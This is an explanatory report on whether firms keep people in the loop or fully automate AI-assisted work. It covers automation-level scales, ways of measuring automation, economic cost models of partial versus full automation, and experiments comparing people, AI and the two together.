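# Human-in-the-loop versus fully automated AI systems: which arrangement firms choose, and what automated sectors show

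## The possible divisions of work, and how to measure which is more common

When an organisation brings an artificial intelligence (AI) system into its work, the people who did that work may keep making decisions with the system's advice, check its output, or handle only the cases it cannot. The organisation may also remove them from the work altogether. Writers usually call the arrangements that keep a person involved "human in the loop" and the one that does not "full automation". They disagree about which of the two firms mostly choose, and about which lasts longer. The disagreement matters most in work such as lending, medicine and transport, where mistakes have serious consequences and someone must be held responsible for them.

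Part of the dispute is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "human in the loop" for different arrangements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields. In aviation it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons it meant a person who must authorise a consequential action. In machine learning it meant someone whose feedback helps to train the model. A statistic about "humans in the loop" could therefore cover a pilot, an officer approving a strike or a contractor labelling photographs.

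### Six arrangements

Ordered by how much a person still does, the possibilities run roughly like this:

1. A person works alone. A café manager writes next week's rota from memory and a wall calendar.
2. A person decides, with advice from AI. A delivery driver looks at the route the navigation app suggests, and takes it or doesn't.
3. AI produces something and a person approves it. A customer-service agent reads the reply the software has drafted and presses send; until then nothing reaches the customer. This is human in the loop in the strict sense.
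4. AI acts while a person watches. Adaptive cruise control holds a car's speed and distance, and the driver keeps a foot near the brake. The usual name is human on the loop.
5. AI completes the ordinary cases and passes the others to a person, which is exception handling. An airport passport gate compares a face with a photograph, opens for most travellers and sends the rest to an officer at a desk.
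6. AI acts alone and someone audits later. A spam filter removes messages all month, and at the end of it an administrator looks through a sample. This is full automation, since no person acts on the individual case.

The clearest of these divisions is between approving and watching. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe an approval as a gate and a veto as a switch. If the person steps away, a system with a gate produces nothing until they return, while a system with a switch keeps running. Baum and Laux count a compulsory sign-off as a gate however routine it has become. That is a sensible rule for classifying systems, but it doesn't ensure that the person checks carefully. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents (programs that carry out many steps of a job by themselves), who click through so many permission requests that they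 stop looking closely at what they approve. Watching has a similar weakness. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, advises against giving anyone a pure monitoring task for more than 20 minutes at a time.

Exception handling differs from both because nobody looks at the ordinary cases. The officer at the desk sees only the travellers whom the gate has rejected. If the gate wrongly matches a face and opens, no one finds out, so the arrangement's safety depends on how well the software identifies doubtful cases.

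Later audits are harder to classify. Baum and Laux treat them as a delayed form of human on the loop, because an auditor can still change how the system behaves in future. But the audited decisions have already taken effect, which matters most to the people affected. If a firm instead holds a day's decisions until someone has reviewed the batch, a person can still change them, so the arrangement belongs higher on the list.

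A single product can combine several divisions of work. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. "Human in the loop" therefore describes the car's lane changes but not its braking.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) divides the work differently. It uses "AI in the loop" for a person who decides with AI advice, and reserves "human in the loop" for AI that makes the decisions with selective human intervention. The latter is close to exception handling, which is two places further down the list than the arrangement Baum and Laux call "human in the loop".

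### Where the scales came from

The practice of ranking these arrangements began with research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report from MIT's Man-Machine Systems Lab, reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over parts of the job. At the same lab, an operator could program the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, press a button, and get control back once the nut came free. There were now many possible divisions of work between steering every motion and steering none, and the report ranked them on a ten-level scale.

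Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added a second dimension. They split a system's work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each function its own level. Software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram may do much of the analysis and none of the choosing, which a single level for the whole system would hide. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux object that the scale counts this change as just one more step, although it is the point at which the work stops depending on a person.

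In 1995 Endsley and Kiris proposed a shorter list of five levels, which MITRE, an American research organisation, summarises as no automation, decision support, a system that acts with a person's agreement, a system that acts unless a person vetoes it, and full automation. The list omits exception handling, probably because it describes a single decision, whereas exception handling is a way for a firm to divide many cases between software and staff. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales from the undersea scale, through the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, to new scales for AI agents.

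*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its main argument is that the user's role is a design choice, separate from the system's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined task. A rise in AI capability therefore does not by itself show that firms have changed how they divide work between people and AI.

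In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) built a scale of human involvement that runs from H1, where the agent handles a task alone, to H5, where it cannot function without continuous human involvement. They asked 1,500 American workers to rate tasks from their own occupations. In 45.2% of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted H3, an equal partnership. These ratings reflect workers' preferences, and employers may choose other arrangements.

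### Why the unit has to come first

All these scales give different answers when applied to a step, a task, a job or a firm. A step is a single operation, a task is a group of operations done together, a job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one worker to do, and a firm is a collection of jobs.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the first three with a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. Suppose AI fetches the data, builds the analysis and drafts the report in one run, and the data scientist checks only the finished draft. Two of the five steps are then fully automated, because nobody reviews the data or the analysis separately. The same work makes up three tasks (the question, the AI run with its check, and the presentation), and none of them is fully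 automated, because a person takes part in each. The job isn't fully automated either, because the firm still employs a data scientist. Demirer and colleagues also point out that their "step" is what older economic models call a "task", so two papers that report a percentage of automated tasks may be measuring different things.

Counting by job makes full automation look very rare. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) count an average of 18.5 tasks per occupation in the US Labor Department's occupational database, and nearly four subtasks per task, so an occupation can lose dozens of subtasks and still exist. Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports a finding from Bessen's *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016). Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, lift operator was the only one whose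 disappearance by 2010 Bessen could attribute largely to automation. But he defines automation as machines doing part or all of a task, and by that definition it had reached far more than one occupation. Freund and Mann also read the historical record as showing that automation changes the tasks within a job long before it eliminates the job.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because a study that starts from today's occupations will miss some of the most complete automation of the past. Work tends to drop off the lists of what people do for a living once machines do all of it. People no longer think of connecting a telephone call, for example, as a task that somebody automated.

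### An insurer with 1,000 claims

A hypothetical insurer's staff used to handle 1,000 claims a week at 12 minutes each, which took 200 hours. Software now settles 900 of those claims, and staff spend 30 minutes on each of the other 100, which takes 50 hours. The work is 90% automated when measured by decisions and 75% automated when measured by labour time, since staff hours fell from 200 to 50. It is also correct to call the firm as a whole a human-machine arrangement, because it could not complete its week's business without its claims staff.

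The gap between 90% and 75% has two possible causes. The 100 claims may always have been the hard ones, taking half an hour each, while the easy ones that the software removed took 10 minutes each. Or every claim may have taken 12 minutes before, and the 100 now take longer because staff must first work out what the software did. In that case, the software saved 180 hours but added 30. Both explanations fit the same total hours before and after the change, so comparing those totals cannot distinguish between them.

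If the insurer's lawyers also require a handler to approve each of the 900 settlements, at one minute apiece, that adds 15 hours of work a week.

| Measure | Software settles 900 alone | A handler also approves each of the 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions with no person acting on them | 90% | 0% |
| Labour time saved | 75% | 67.5% |
| Full-time posts needed, at 40 hours (formerly 5) | 1.25 | about 1.6 |
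| Claims for which a named handler answers | 10% | 100% |

Adding one minute of human work per claim changes the insurer from mostly automated to not automated at all if we count decisions, but makes little difference if we count hours. Someone can therefore cite the decisions to show that people remain in charge, even when the hours support concerns about employment.

Each measure suits a different question. The share of decisions measures how often a result takes effect without anyone acting on it, and the share of labour time measures how much human work the system has displaced. The share of jobs is closest to what most people fear, but it also depends on demand. If cheaper claims handling brought the insurer four times as many customers, with the same mix of claims, it would need its five handlers again. The share of cases where a named person answers for the result is the measure that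 matters in court, and it can differ from the other three. If the insurer's head of claims is personally answerable for every settlement, the figure in the last row is 100% in both columns, even though no person has looked at most of the files in the first column.

None of the four measures accounts for how much is at stake in each case. If the 900 simple claims average £500 and the 100 difficult ones £20,000, the software settles 90% of the claims but only about 18% of their total value. Where errors are costly, software may make most of the decisions while people still handle most of the risk.

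Totals across an industry have the same problem. If 99 small insurers each settle 1,000 claims by hand and one large insurer settles a million by software, 99% of the firms use people, but software makes 91% of the decisions.

### Lasting arrangements and passing ones

Even a good count describes only one date, so it may not show whether an arrangement is lasting or a stage. A lasting arrangement is one that firms keep as the technology improves. In a stage, they drop the person once the system is good enough or cheap enough. In 1940, according to the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, 60% of the telephone exchanges in the AT&T system were dial exchanges, where callers placed their own calls. A survey of the network that year would have found operators and machines dividing the work, but that division did not last.

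Many people who work with AI expect something similar. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described human in the loop as the present default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One participant, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. These participants have a professional interest in the systems, and their forecast may not come true. The interviews also include a defence case in which national law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, so better technology alone would not change that arrangement. Li and colleagues argue that costs will often lead firms to stop permanently at partial automation, in which a person and a machine each do part of the same work.

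The reason a person is still involved matters because it affects how secure their role is. Someone who stays because the software makes too many mistakes has a less secure role than someone who stays because the law requires it, though laws change too. A long period without change is poor evidence that an arrangement will last. In the model of Demirer and colleagues, AI can improve for some time without changing the cheapest division of work, and then one further improvement shifts several steps to the machine at once.

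### What each kind of evidence can answer

Economic models can show when a cost-minimising firm would stop short of full automation, given assumptions about wages, accuracy and the cost of errors, but they don't show whether real firms behave that way. Laboratory experiments test whether a person working with AI gets better results than either would alone, which helps show whether keeping the person is worth the money. Trials inside lenders, employers and hospitals make the same comparison using real decisions, usually in one organisation and for a limited time.

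The best evidence on whether a division of work lasts is historical. Telephone exchanges, lifts, banks and stock exchanges show whether people kept a role over decades of automation, though the machines were far less flexible than present AI. Operating records from aircraft, metros, robotaxis and ports show who still watches or steps in when a failure could kill someone.

Records of how people use deployed AI are recent and very large. They typically classify conversations as "augmented" or "automated", so they do not directly measure how many decisions or hours of labour are automated. Employer surveys come closer to measuring jobs, but they depend on what managers know and are willing to report. Cases of companies that cut staff and then rehired them are a useful check. Court rulings, statutes and official inquiries provide evidence on the remaining measure, the named person who answers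 for the result. They over-represent cases that went wrong and cannot show how common an arrangement is.

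## Economic models of when full automation costs less than partial automation

A firm that cares only about cost will keep people on part of a task as long as a more accurate machine would cost more than the labour it saved. Li and colleagues built a model on this idea using figures for the American economy. They chose computer vision, software that classifies images, because researchers have measured how its accuracy rises as developers spend more on it.

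### What the last stretch of accuracy costs

When people do a task without automation, it costs the firm wτY a year, where w is the cost of an hour of labour, τ is the number of hours each decision takes and Y is the number of decisions a year. A factory that inspects 50,000 parts a year, at six minutes a part and $40 an hour, spends $200,000.

Suppose the firm now considers a vision system. Only a share of the workers' time, δ, goes on looking, and the system can replace only that share. (Someone who inspects a truck also listens to the engine.) Within the looking, the system saves a fraction r of the labour, and r rises with the system's accuracy, a. Building and running the system costs κ. The firm's total cost is then

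[δ(1 − r(a)) + (1 − δ)]wτY + κ(a, Y)

The first term in the brackets represents the looking that people still do, and the second represents the rest of the task. The firm picks the accuracy that minimizes the total, or does without the system if no accuracy brings the total below wτY. When r = 1, the software does all the looking. Li and colleagues call this full automation, although people may still do the rest of the task.

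The argument depends on how fast κ rises with accuracy. To measure this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an existing image model (trained it further on particular tasks), using 80 combinations of model size, number of training images and number of categories. They scored each result by its loss, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. More data, more training and a larger model all reduced the loss, but each further increase helped less. For a yes/no task, their estimates imply that each halving of the part of the loss that comes from too little training multiplies the number of training steps needed by nearly six.

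The other half of the model links accuracy to labour saved, and here Li and colleagues borrow the idea of entropy from information theory. Entropy measures how much uncertainty there is before anyone looks. It is 0.69 for a yes/no question with equally likely answers, and 6.2 for a choice among 500 equally likely species. People who do the task bring the uncertainty down to whatever level their normal error rate leaves. If the software covers part of that distance, people cover the rest:

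r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

Suppose a yes/no inspection starts with an uncertainty of 0.69. People normally reduce it to 0.10, and the software alone reduces it to 0.20. The software therefore achieves 0.49 of the required 0.59 reduction, so r is 0.83 and people keep 17% of the inspection work.

This assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Li and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which reaction times rose linearly with the entropy of the choice, and later work on reading times. Those tasks take moments, but a radiologist who receives a shortlist of three possible diagnoses may still have to study the whole scan, in which case the shortlist saves less time than the formula implies.

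Extra spending on an AI system has diminishing returns. It saves a lot of labour on a hard task that a small system does badly, but rather little on an easy task that is already mostly automated. Li and colleagues compared a small system with one that had four times as many images, five times as much training and twenty times the model size. The larger system raised the labour saved from 80% to 91% on a yes/no task, and from 35% to 75% on a task with 500 categories.

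### A worked example

Suppose a task costs $1,000,000 a year in labour and workers spend 60% of their time looking. A moderately accurate system that saves 80% of the looking costs $150,000 a year, and one accurate enough to do all of it costs $400,000.

| | Labour | AI cost for one firm | Total for one firm | Total if ten firms share the AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | $1,000,000 | none | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
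| Partial automation (r = 0.8) | $520,000 | $150,000 | $670,000 | $535,000 |
| Full automation of the looking (r = 1) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $440,000 |

A firm on its own should stop at partial automation, because going further would cost another $250,000 for the AI and save only $120,000 of labour. But if ten firms with the same task share one system, each pays $25,000 more and still saves $120,000. Full automation is already cheaper with three firms, at about $533,000 per firm compared with $570,000 for partial automation.

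Even without sharing, partial automation can lose its cost advantage if the last fifth of the looking is slower than the rest. The $120,000 assumes that it takes a fifth of the time. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which models the automation of governance reviews, warns that firms can't tell from success on routine cases whether the remaining cases are more expensive than average. The insurer's leftover claims raised the same problem. If the leftover looking here took twice as long as the formula implies, partial automation would cost $790,000, and its advantage over full automation would almost disappear. In this model, hard exceptions therefore make full automation more attractive, although they are usually an argument for keeping people.

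### Results for the American economy

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations. To determine how accurate the work has to be, they asked 3,778 people to estimate how often workers make mistakes at a task and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. They then set the required accuracy to match the typical human error rate. The paper calls these respondents domain experts, but the researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online survey platform, and asked only for two years of work experience and familiarity with the occupation. Each task received about ten answers on average. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to estimate how many separate judgements and categories each task involved, and five researchers reviewed the estimates.

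If every firm has to build its own systems, automation is cost-effective for only 10.8% of the wages paid for work computer vision could do. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation for 2.4. The main obstacle is a fixed engineering cost of about $3.5 million per system over five years, or roughly $770,000 a year. At $70,000 per worker, a firm would have to save the visual work of 11 full-time employees on one task to cover that cost, before paying for any training images. Few firms have that much of any one task. In the model, more than 99.99% of firms automate nothing.

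The share of pay worth automating rises to 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group use one system for the same task, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shares it. Full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points of the 99.6%. Where partial automation is still the cheapest choice at the industry-group level, the systems do 93.4% of the visual work on average, leaving 6.6% to people.

Li and colleagues expect that firms will often stop permanently at partial automation. Their firm-level figures support this, since partial automation accounts for about three-quarters of what is worth automating, but their economy-wide figures suggest the opposite. Whether partial automation lasts therefore depends on whether firms keep building their own systems or start sharing them. Li and colleagues treat sharing within an industry as the realistic near-term case and sharing across the whole economy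 as an upper bound.

Most work isn't visual, so even with economy-wide sharing, the work worth automating accounts for less than 4% of all American pay. Neither result therefore means that many jobs disappear. Airport security screeners are among the most affected, with 24% of their working time automated, nearly all of it through full automation. For zoologists the share is about 6%, all of it through partial automation, because a system that can tell some 250 species apart is much more expensive than one that can spot a suspicious bag.

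### How far the assumptions hold

The cost figures are the weakest part of the analysis. The engineering cost estimate comes from a single IBM project, which forecast time series rather than classifying images. The largest model in the experiments had 88 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than today's general-purpose models. The survey dates from 2023. A firm can now rent a general-purpose model and describe the task to it in words, so it may not need to collect images or train a model. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access at a known price per use.

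When a firm rents a model, the provider spreads the development cost over many customers, so the example's shared column describes the firm's position better than the single-firm column does, and this favours full automation. The firm still has to connect the model to its own records and test it. This expense may deter it from using AI at all, but if it is the same under both arrangements, it doesn't affect the choice between them. In practice, a firm would probably test more before letting a system work alone, and firms can't easily share the cost of this extra testing.

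Li and colleagues also assign no value to accuracy beyond the human level. Suppose the task in the example involves 100,000 decisions a year and each mistake costs $200. Reducing the error rate from 2% to 1% would then save $200,000 a year, more than the $130,000 by which partial automation was cheaper for a single firm. They argue that costs rise so steeply with accuracy that a system as good as a person will pay for itself well before a better one does. This is persuasive when a firm buys accuracy for one task at a time, but less so for general models, because a provider may improve a model for other reasons and the firm gets the extra accuracy without asking for it.

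The model holds the list of tasks, the wages and the amount of work fixed. Real firms rearrange work around a new machine, and sometimes have to do so before the machine is worth buying. This happened with telephone switching because the operator's task was tied to so many others. The people in the model complete what the software leaves undone, but no one checks the software's finished decisions. A firm that is liable for mistakes may want those checks too, and the model would count them as a cost with no benefit.

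### One check at the end of a chain

Checking is the main human activity in the model of Demirer and colleagues. When AI performs a single step, a person must prompt it and check the output, and the AI tries again until the output is correct. If each check takes t minutes and each attempt succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q minutes of human time on average. When AI performs several steps in a row, as in the data scientist's workflow, checking only once at the end saves time, but an error in any step makes the whole run fail.

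In a three-step task where each check takes a person 10 minutes, an AI that succeeds at each step 90% of the time gets all three right 72.9% of the time. A single check at the end therefore takes 10/0.729, or 13.7 minutes on average, including repeat attempts. Checking each step separately takes three times 10/0.9, or 33.3 minutes. If the AI succeeds at each step only half the time, all three steps succeed on one attempt in eight, so a single final check averages 80 minutes, against 60 for separate checks. The two methods take equal time at a success rate of about 58% per step. Between 50% and about 62%, checking the first two steps together and the third separately takes less time than either method. Above about 62%, a single check at the end is fastest, which removes people from the first two steps and keeps them at the third.

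The paper's cost function is more general. Each step has its own checking time and success rate, and the firm can also give any step to a person working without AI. The time a chain requires is the checking time of its last step divided by the product of all the success rates, so the checking times of the earlier steps don't affect it. In one of the paper's examples, the AI succeeds at the middle step of three only 30% of the time, and a person would do that step in less time. Yet the firm does best by giving all three steps to the AI, which requires 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if it assigns each step separately to the person or the AI, whichever takes less time. This is because the first step is slow for people and easy for the AI, the last is quick to check, and giving the middle step to a person would break the chain.

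The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Demirer and colleagues describe a workflow with two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best to use no AI. If the suitable steps are next to each other, the AI does both and the total time falls from 28 units to about 24. Counting the tasks that AI can do would not distinguish these two cases.

These savings depend on the model's assumptions that the person catches every failure and that a failed attempt wastes only the time for another prompt and check. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses one bad result in 20. In the example with the unreliable middle step, about three attempts in four fail, so the reviewer sees many bad results, and roughly one accepted result in eight would be wrong. That error rate might be acceptable in a marketing department but not in a hospital. Demirer and colleagues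 also treat attempts as independent, but an AI that misread the request the first time may well misread it again, and retries would then take more time than the formula suggests.

Demirer and colleagues define a chain as always ending in a human check. Their model can explain why a firm would remove people from intermediate steps, but it can't be used to predict whether the firm would also drop the final check.

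### Tests of the chain model

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions on two collections of workflows. The first covers 872 occupations from the Labor Department's database, which does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to order them. The second covers 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had written down in order. The researchers used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify which tasks people already do with AI.

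The first prediction is that steps done with AI should come in unbroken runs. The runs were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, but they were longer than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random. The second prediction is that AI should be more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring ones. Among similar tasks in different occupations, having AI do a neighbouring step raised the probability that it did the task by four to six percentage points, once the researchers had allowed for the type of occupation or activity. For comparison, AI performed about 13% of all the tasks in that collection. Whether AI did the steps two places away made no clear difference.

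The third prediction, that firms use AI less when the steps suited to it are scattered, held in the business processes, where the order of steps is documented. In the occupations, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues suggest that a language model's guesses about the order of steps are too noisy to reveal the effect. This is plausible, though the business processes also cover a much narrower range of work.

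The paper describes all of these results as associations, not causal effects. Neighbouring steps may simply resemble each other in ways the statistical controls miss. The tests also combine conversations in which AI did the whole task with those in which it helped a person, so they show where people use AI but not where anyone checks it. The model's central idea, that firms save money by replacing several checks with one, remains untested. The average run was 1.45 steps, so long unsupervised chains were still rare in these data.

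### When one weak task spoils the rest

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead assumes that the qualities of a worker's tasks multiply, so one task done badly ruins the product however good the others are. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among the tasks, so when a machine takes one over, the worker spends the freed time on the rest and does them better.

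*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, from the economics newsletter aleximas, describes the model in enough detail to work through an example. A worker has eight hours and four tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. Two hours of work produces a quality of 1. The table shows the day's output for a machine that is slightly worse than the worker was at first, and for one that is better.

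| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Output if machine quality is 0.8 | Output if machine quality is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.0 | 13.5 |
| 4 | none | 0.4 | 5.1 |

Even the worse machine nearly doubles output when it takes over one task, because the worker then does the other three much better. The last column also shows why a firm might automate several tasks at once. Suppose each machine costs the equivalent of 3 units of output. Automating one task adds only 2.6 units, so a firm that considered its tasks one at a time would not automate any of them. Automating three adds 12.5 units for a cost of 9.

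In both columns, output falls sharply when the firm automates the last task, because the machine replaces a worker who was spending the whole day on it. The machine would need a quality of 4 to match that worker. Below that quality, the firm gains from removing the worker only if the wage it saves exceeds the value of the lost output plus the cost of the extra machine. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices that add up the share of a job's tasks AI could do will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

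But the wage is also the largest saving available, and the firm gets it only by automating every task. As aleximas points out, a $10 million investment in automating one task is far more attractive if that task is the last one left than if 19 others remain. Jobs with a few core tasks, such as long-haul truck driving, are therefore more exposed than jobs with many, such as management consulting. A worker's pay could also rise for years as machines took over the surrounding tasks, and the job could then end suddenly.

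The example probably exaggerates the benefit of focus because it assumes that doubling the time spent on a task doubles its quality, which is true of few tasks. A consultant who spends eight hours on a slide deck instead of four may improve it only a little. If quality levels off, the worker's advantage on the last task shrinks and a machine can match the worker sooner.

### People who stop trying

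These models assume that people do their share of the work reliably. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, an employer decides whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices are closer to what the employer wants. The person can find out more about the options, but this takes effort, and the person has less reason to make that effort if the AI will decide. An employer who needs the effort is more likely to give the person the final say, to spend less on the AI's reliability, and even to adopt an AI that may be biased.

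In the model, a firm may choose a worse AI on purpose because a very reliable one gives people an excuse to stop paying attention. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2020) on the model compares this risk to falling asleep at the wheel.

In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person accepts the AI's answer unless their own is more likely to be right by a large enough margin. That margin is the cost of the effort divided by what the person gains from being right instead of wrong. Suppose a reviewer would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%. Thinking a case through costs the reviewer the equivalent of $1, and a right answer is worth $10 more to them than a wrong one. The extra five percentage points are then worth 50 cents, so the reviewer accepts the AI's answer, even though their own would more likely have been right. The employer's loss from a wrong answer affects this choice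 only if the reviewer bears some of it.

Employers find it harder to keep reviewers vigilant as AI becomes more reliable, because there are fewer mistakes to find. A reviewer who sees 50 cases a day has about five mistakes to find each day if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, but only about one a month if it is wrong one time in a thousand. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by Bastani and Cachon (2025) with this result. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) provides some experimental support, as people in its online fact-checking experiment made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Online fact-checkers have little at stake, though, so a doctor or loan officer may behave differently.

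Reviewers' effort also affects the cost comparison. In the $1,000,000 example, the firm pays people $120,000 for the visual checks that the software leaves to them, expecting them to bring the result up to the required accuracy. If they begin to accept whatever the software suggests, the firm pays the same amount for a less accurate result. It could give reviewers a greater stake in the outcome or real authority, both of which may cost money. It could also send them only the doubtful cases, where their attention is more likely to improve the result, or decide that inattentive checks aren't worth paying for. The models don't establish which of these options is generally cheapest, but they show that a firm can't assume a person's contribution will stay constant as the AI improves.

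### Whether a whole economy could stay partly automated

All these models take the AI's abilities as given at any one time. Over decades, those abilities depend partly on the economy, because work generates data that developers use to train AI. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models this feedback across a whole economy. Each task goes to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and doing more of a task generates more data about it, which makes machines better at it.

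How far automation goes in the long run depends on two quantities. The first, σ, measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in a task's relative price reduces its relative use by about 2%. The second, η, measures how strongly extra data raises a machine's productivity. Farboodi and colleagues prove that, when data stay specific to each task, the economy becomes fully automated in the long run if σ is no greater than 1/η, but can remain partly automated for ever if σ is higher. If η is 0.5, for example, the threshold for σ is 2.

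When an economy can't easily substitute one task for another, it has to keep performing all of them. Machines and data therefore flow even to the tasks where AI lags, until AI catches up and the economy is fully automated. When substitution is easy, the economy relies more on the tasks where AI is already good. Those tasks generate still more data, AI falls further behind on the others, and people keep doing them. Wages grow without limit in this partly automated economy but eventually stagnate in the fully automated one.

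This appears to contradict Gans and Goldfarb, who argue that when tasks depend on each other, the remaining human work becomes more valuable. The models differ in whether machines can learn that work. Gans and Goldfarb assume that machine quality is fixed, so the person remains the bottleneck and their work gains value. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, the same bottleneck attracts the capital and data that remove it. Workers could quite possibly experience both effects, one after the other.

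The condition for staying partly automated also depends on data about one task being useless for any other. Farboodi and colleagues show that if data from one task help with others, even indirectly through a series of related tasks, and these links connect the whole economy, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η. Such links are more plausible for today's general models, which learn from many kinds of work at once, than for the vision systems that Li and colleagues studied. However, the economic model leaves out liability, accuracy requirements and the wish to have a person in charge, any of which might keep people on a task even when a machine is cheaper.

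Even where full automation eventually happens, it happens slowly. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time, so each further reduction takes longer than the last. For example, if the share were 10% after ten years and fell in inverse proportion to time, it would be 5% after 20 years and 1% only after 100. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but paying a person costs less at the going price of computing.

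## Laboratory experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

A firm that pays someone to work with an AI system usually expects the pair to make better decisions than the system would alone. Researchers test this by giving the same task to people, to the AI, and to people who have the AI's help. They call the result augmentation if the pair beats the person alone, and synergy if it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is a reason to buy AI, but when the AI alone outperforms the person alone, only synergy shows that the person still improves the decisions.

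Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured errors or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common unit, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), slightly adjusted for small samples. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the human-AI pairs scored 2.3 points lower on average.

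People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, and how much worse depended on the task and on whether the person or the AI was better at it.

| Results included | Pair compared with the better of person or AI (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
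| Creation (open-ended work, such as writing) | +0.19 |
| Tasks where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Tasks where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with a team that ran the same experiment on several tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI alone with 73%, and people who saw the AI's answers with 69%. The AI's answers helped people considerably, but the AI was more accurate alone. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, and it implies that a permanent human reviewer may start to lower the AI's accuracy if the AI overtakes people at the task. However, the experiments compared different tasks and did not follow one task as the AI improved.

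The result for creative work comes from only 34 measurements, too few to rule out an effect of zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks go better because they combine original ideas with routine filling-in, which a person and an AI can divide between them. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. The averages therefore describe people who decide with AI advice and provide little evidence about exception handling.

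### Experiments with generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so none tested current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. In the October 2026 run, as in the 2024 analysis, pairs of a person and an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to g = −0.20. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

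Few experiments include a test of the AI by itself, so the estimate of −0.35 comes from 54 of the 451. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the process. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so most of the AI models tested are probably older than those firms can buy now.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found the opposite in one large dataset, in which 667 people answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o got 71%, but people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, raised people's scores by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

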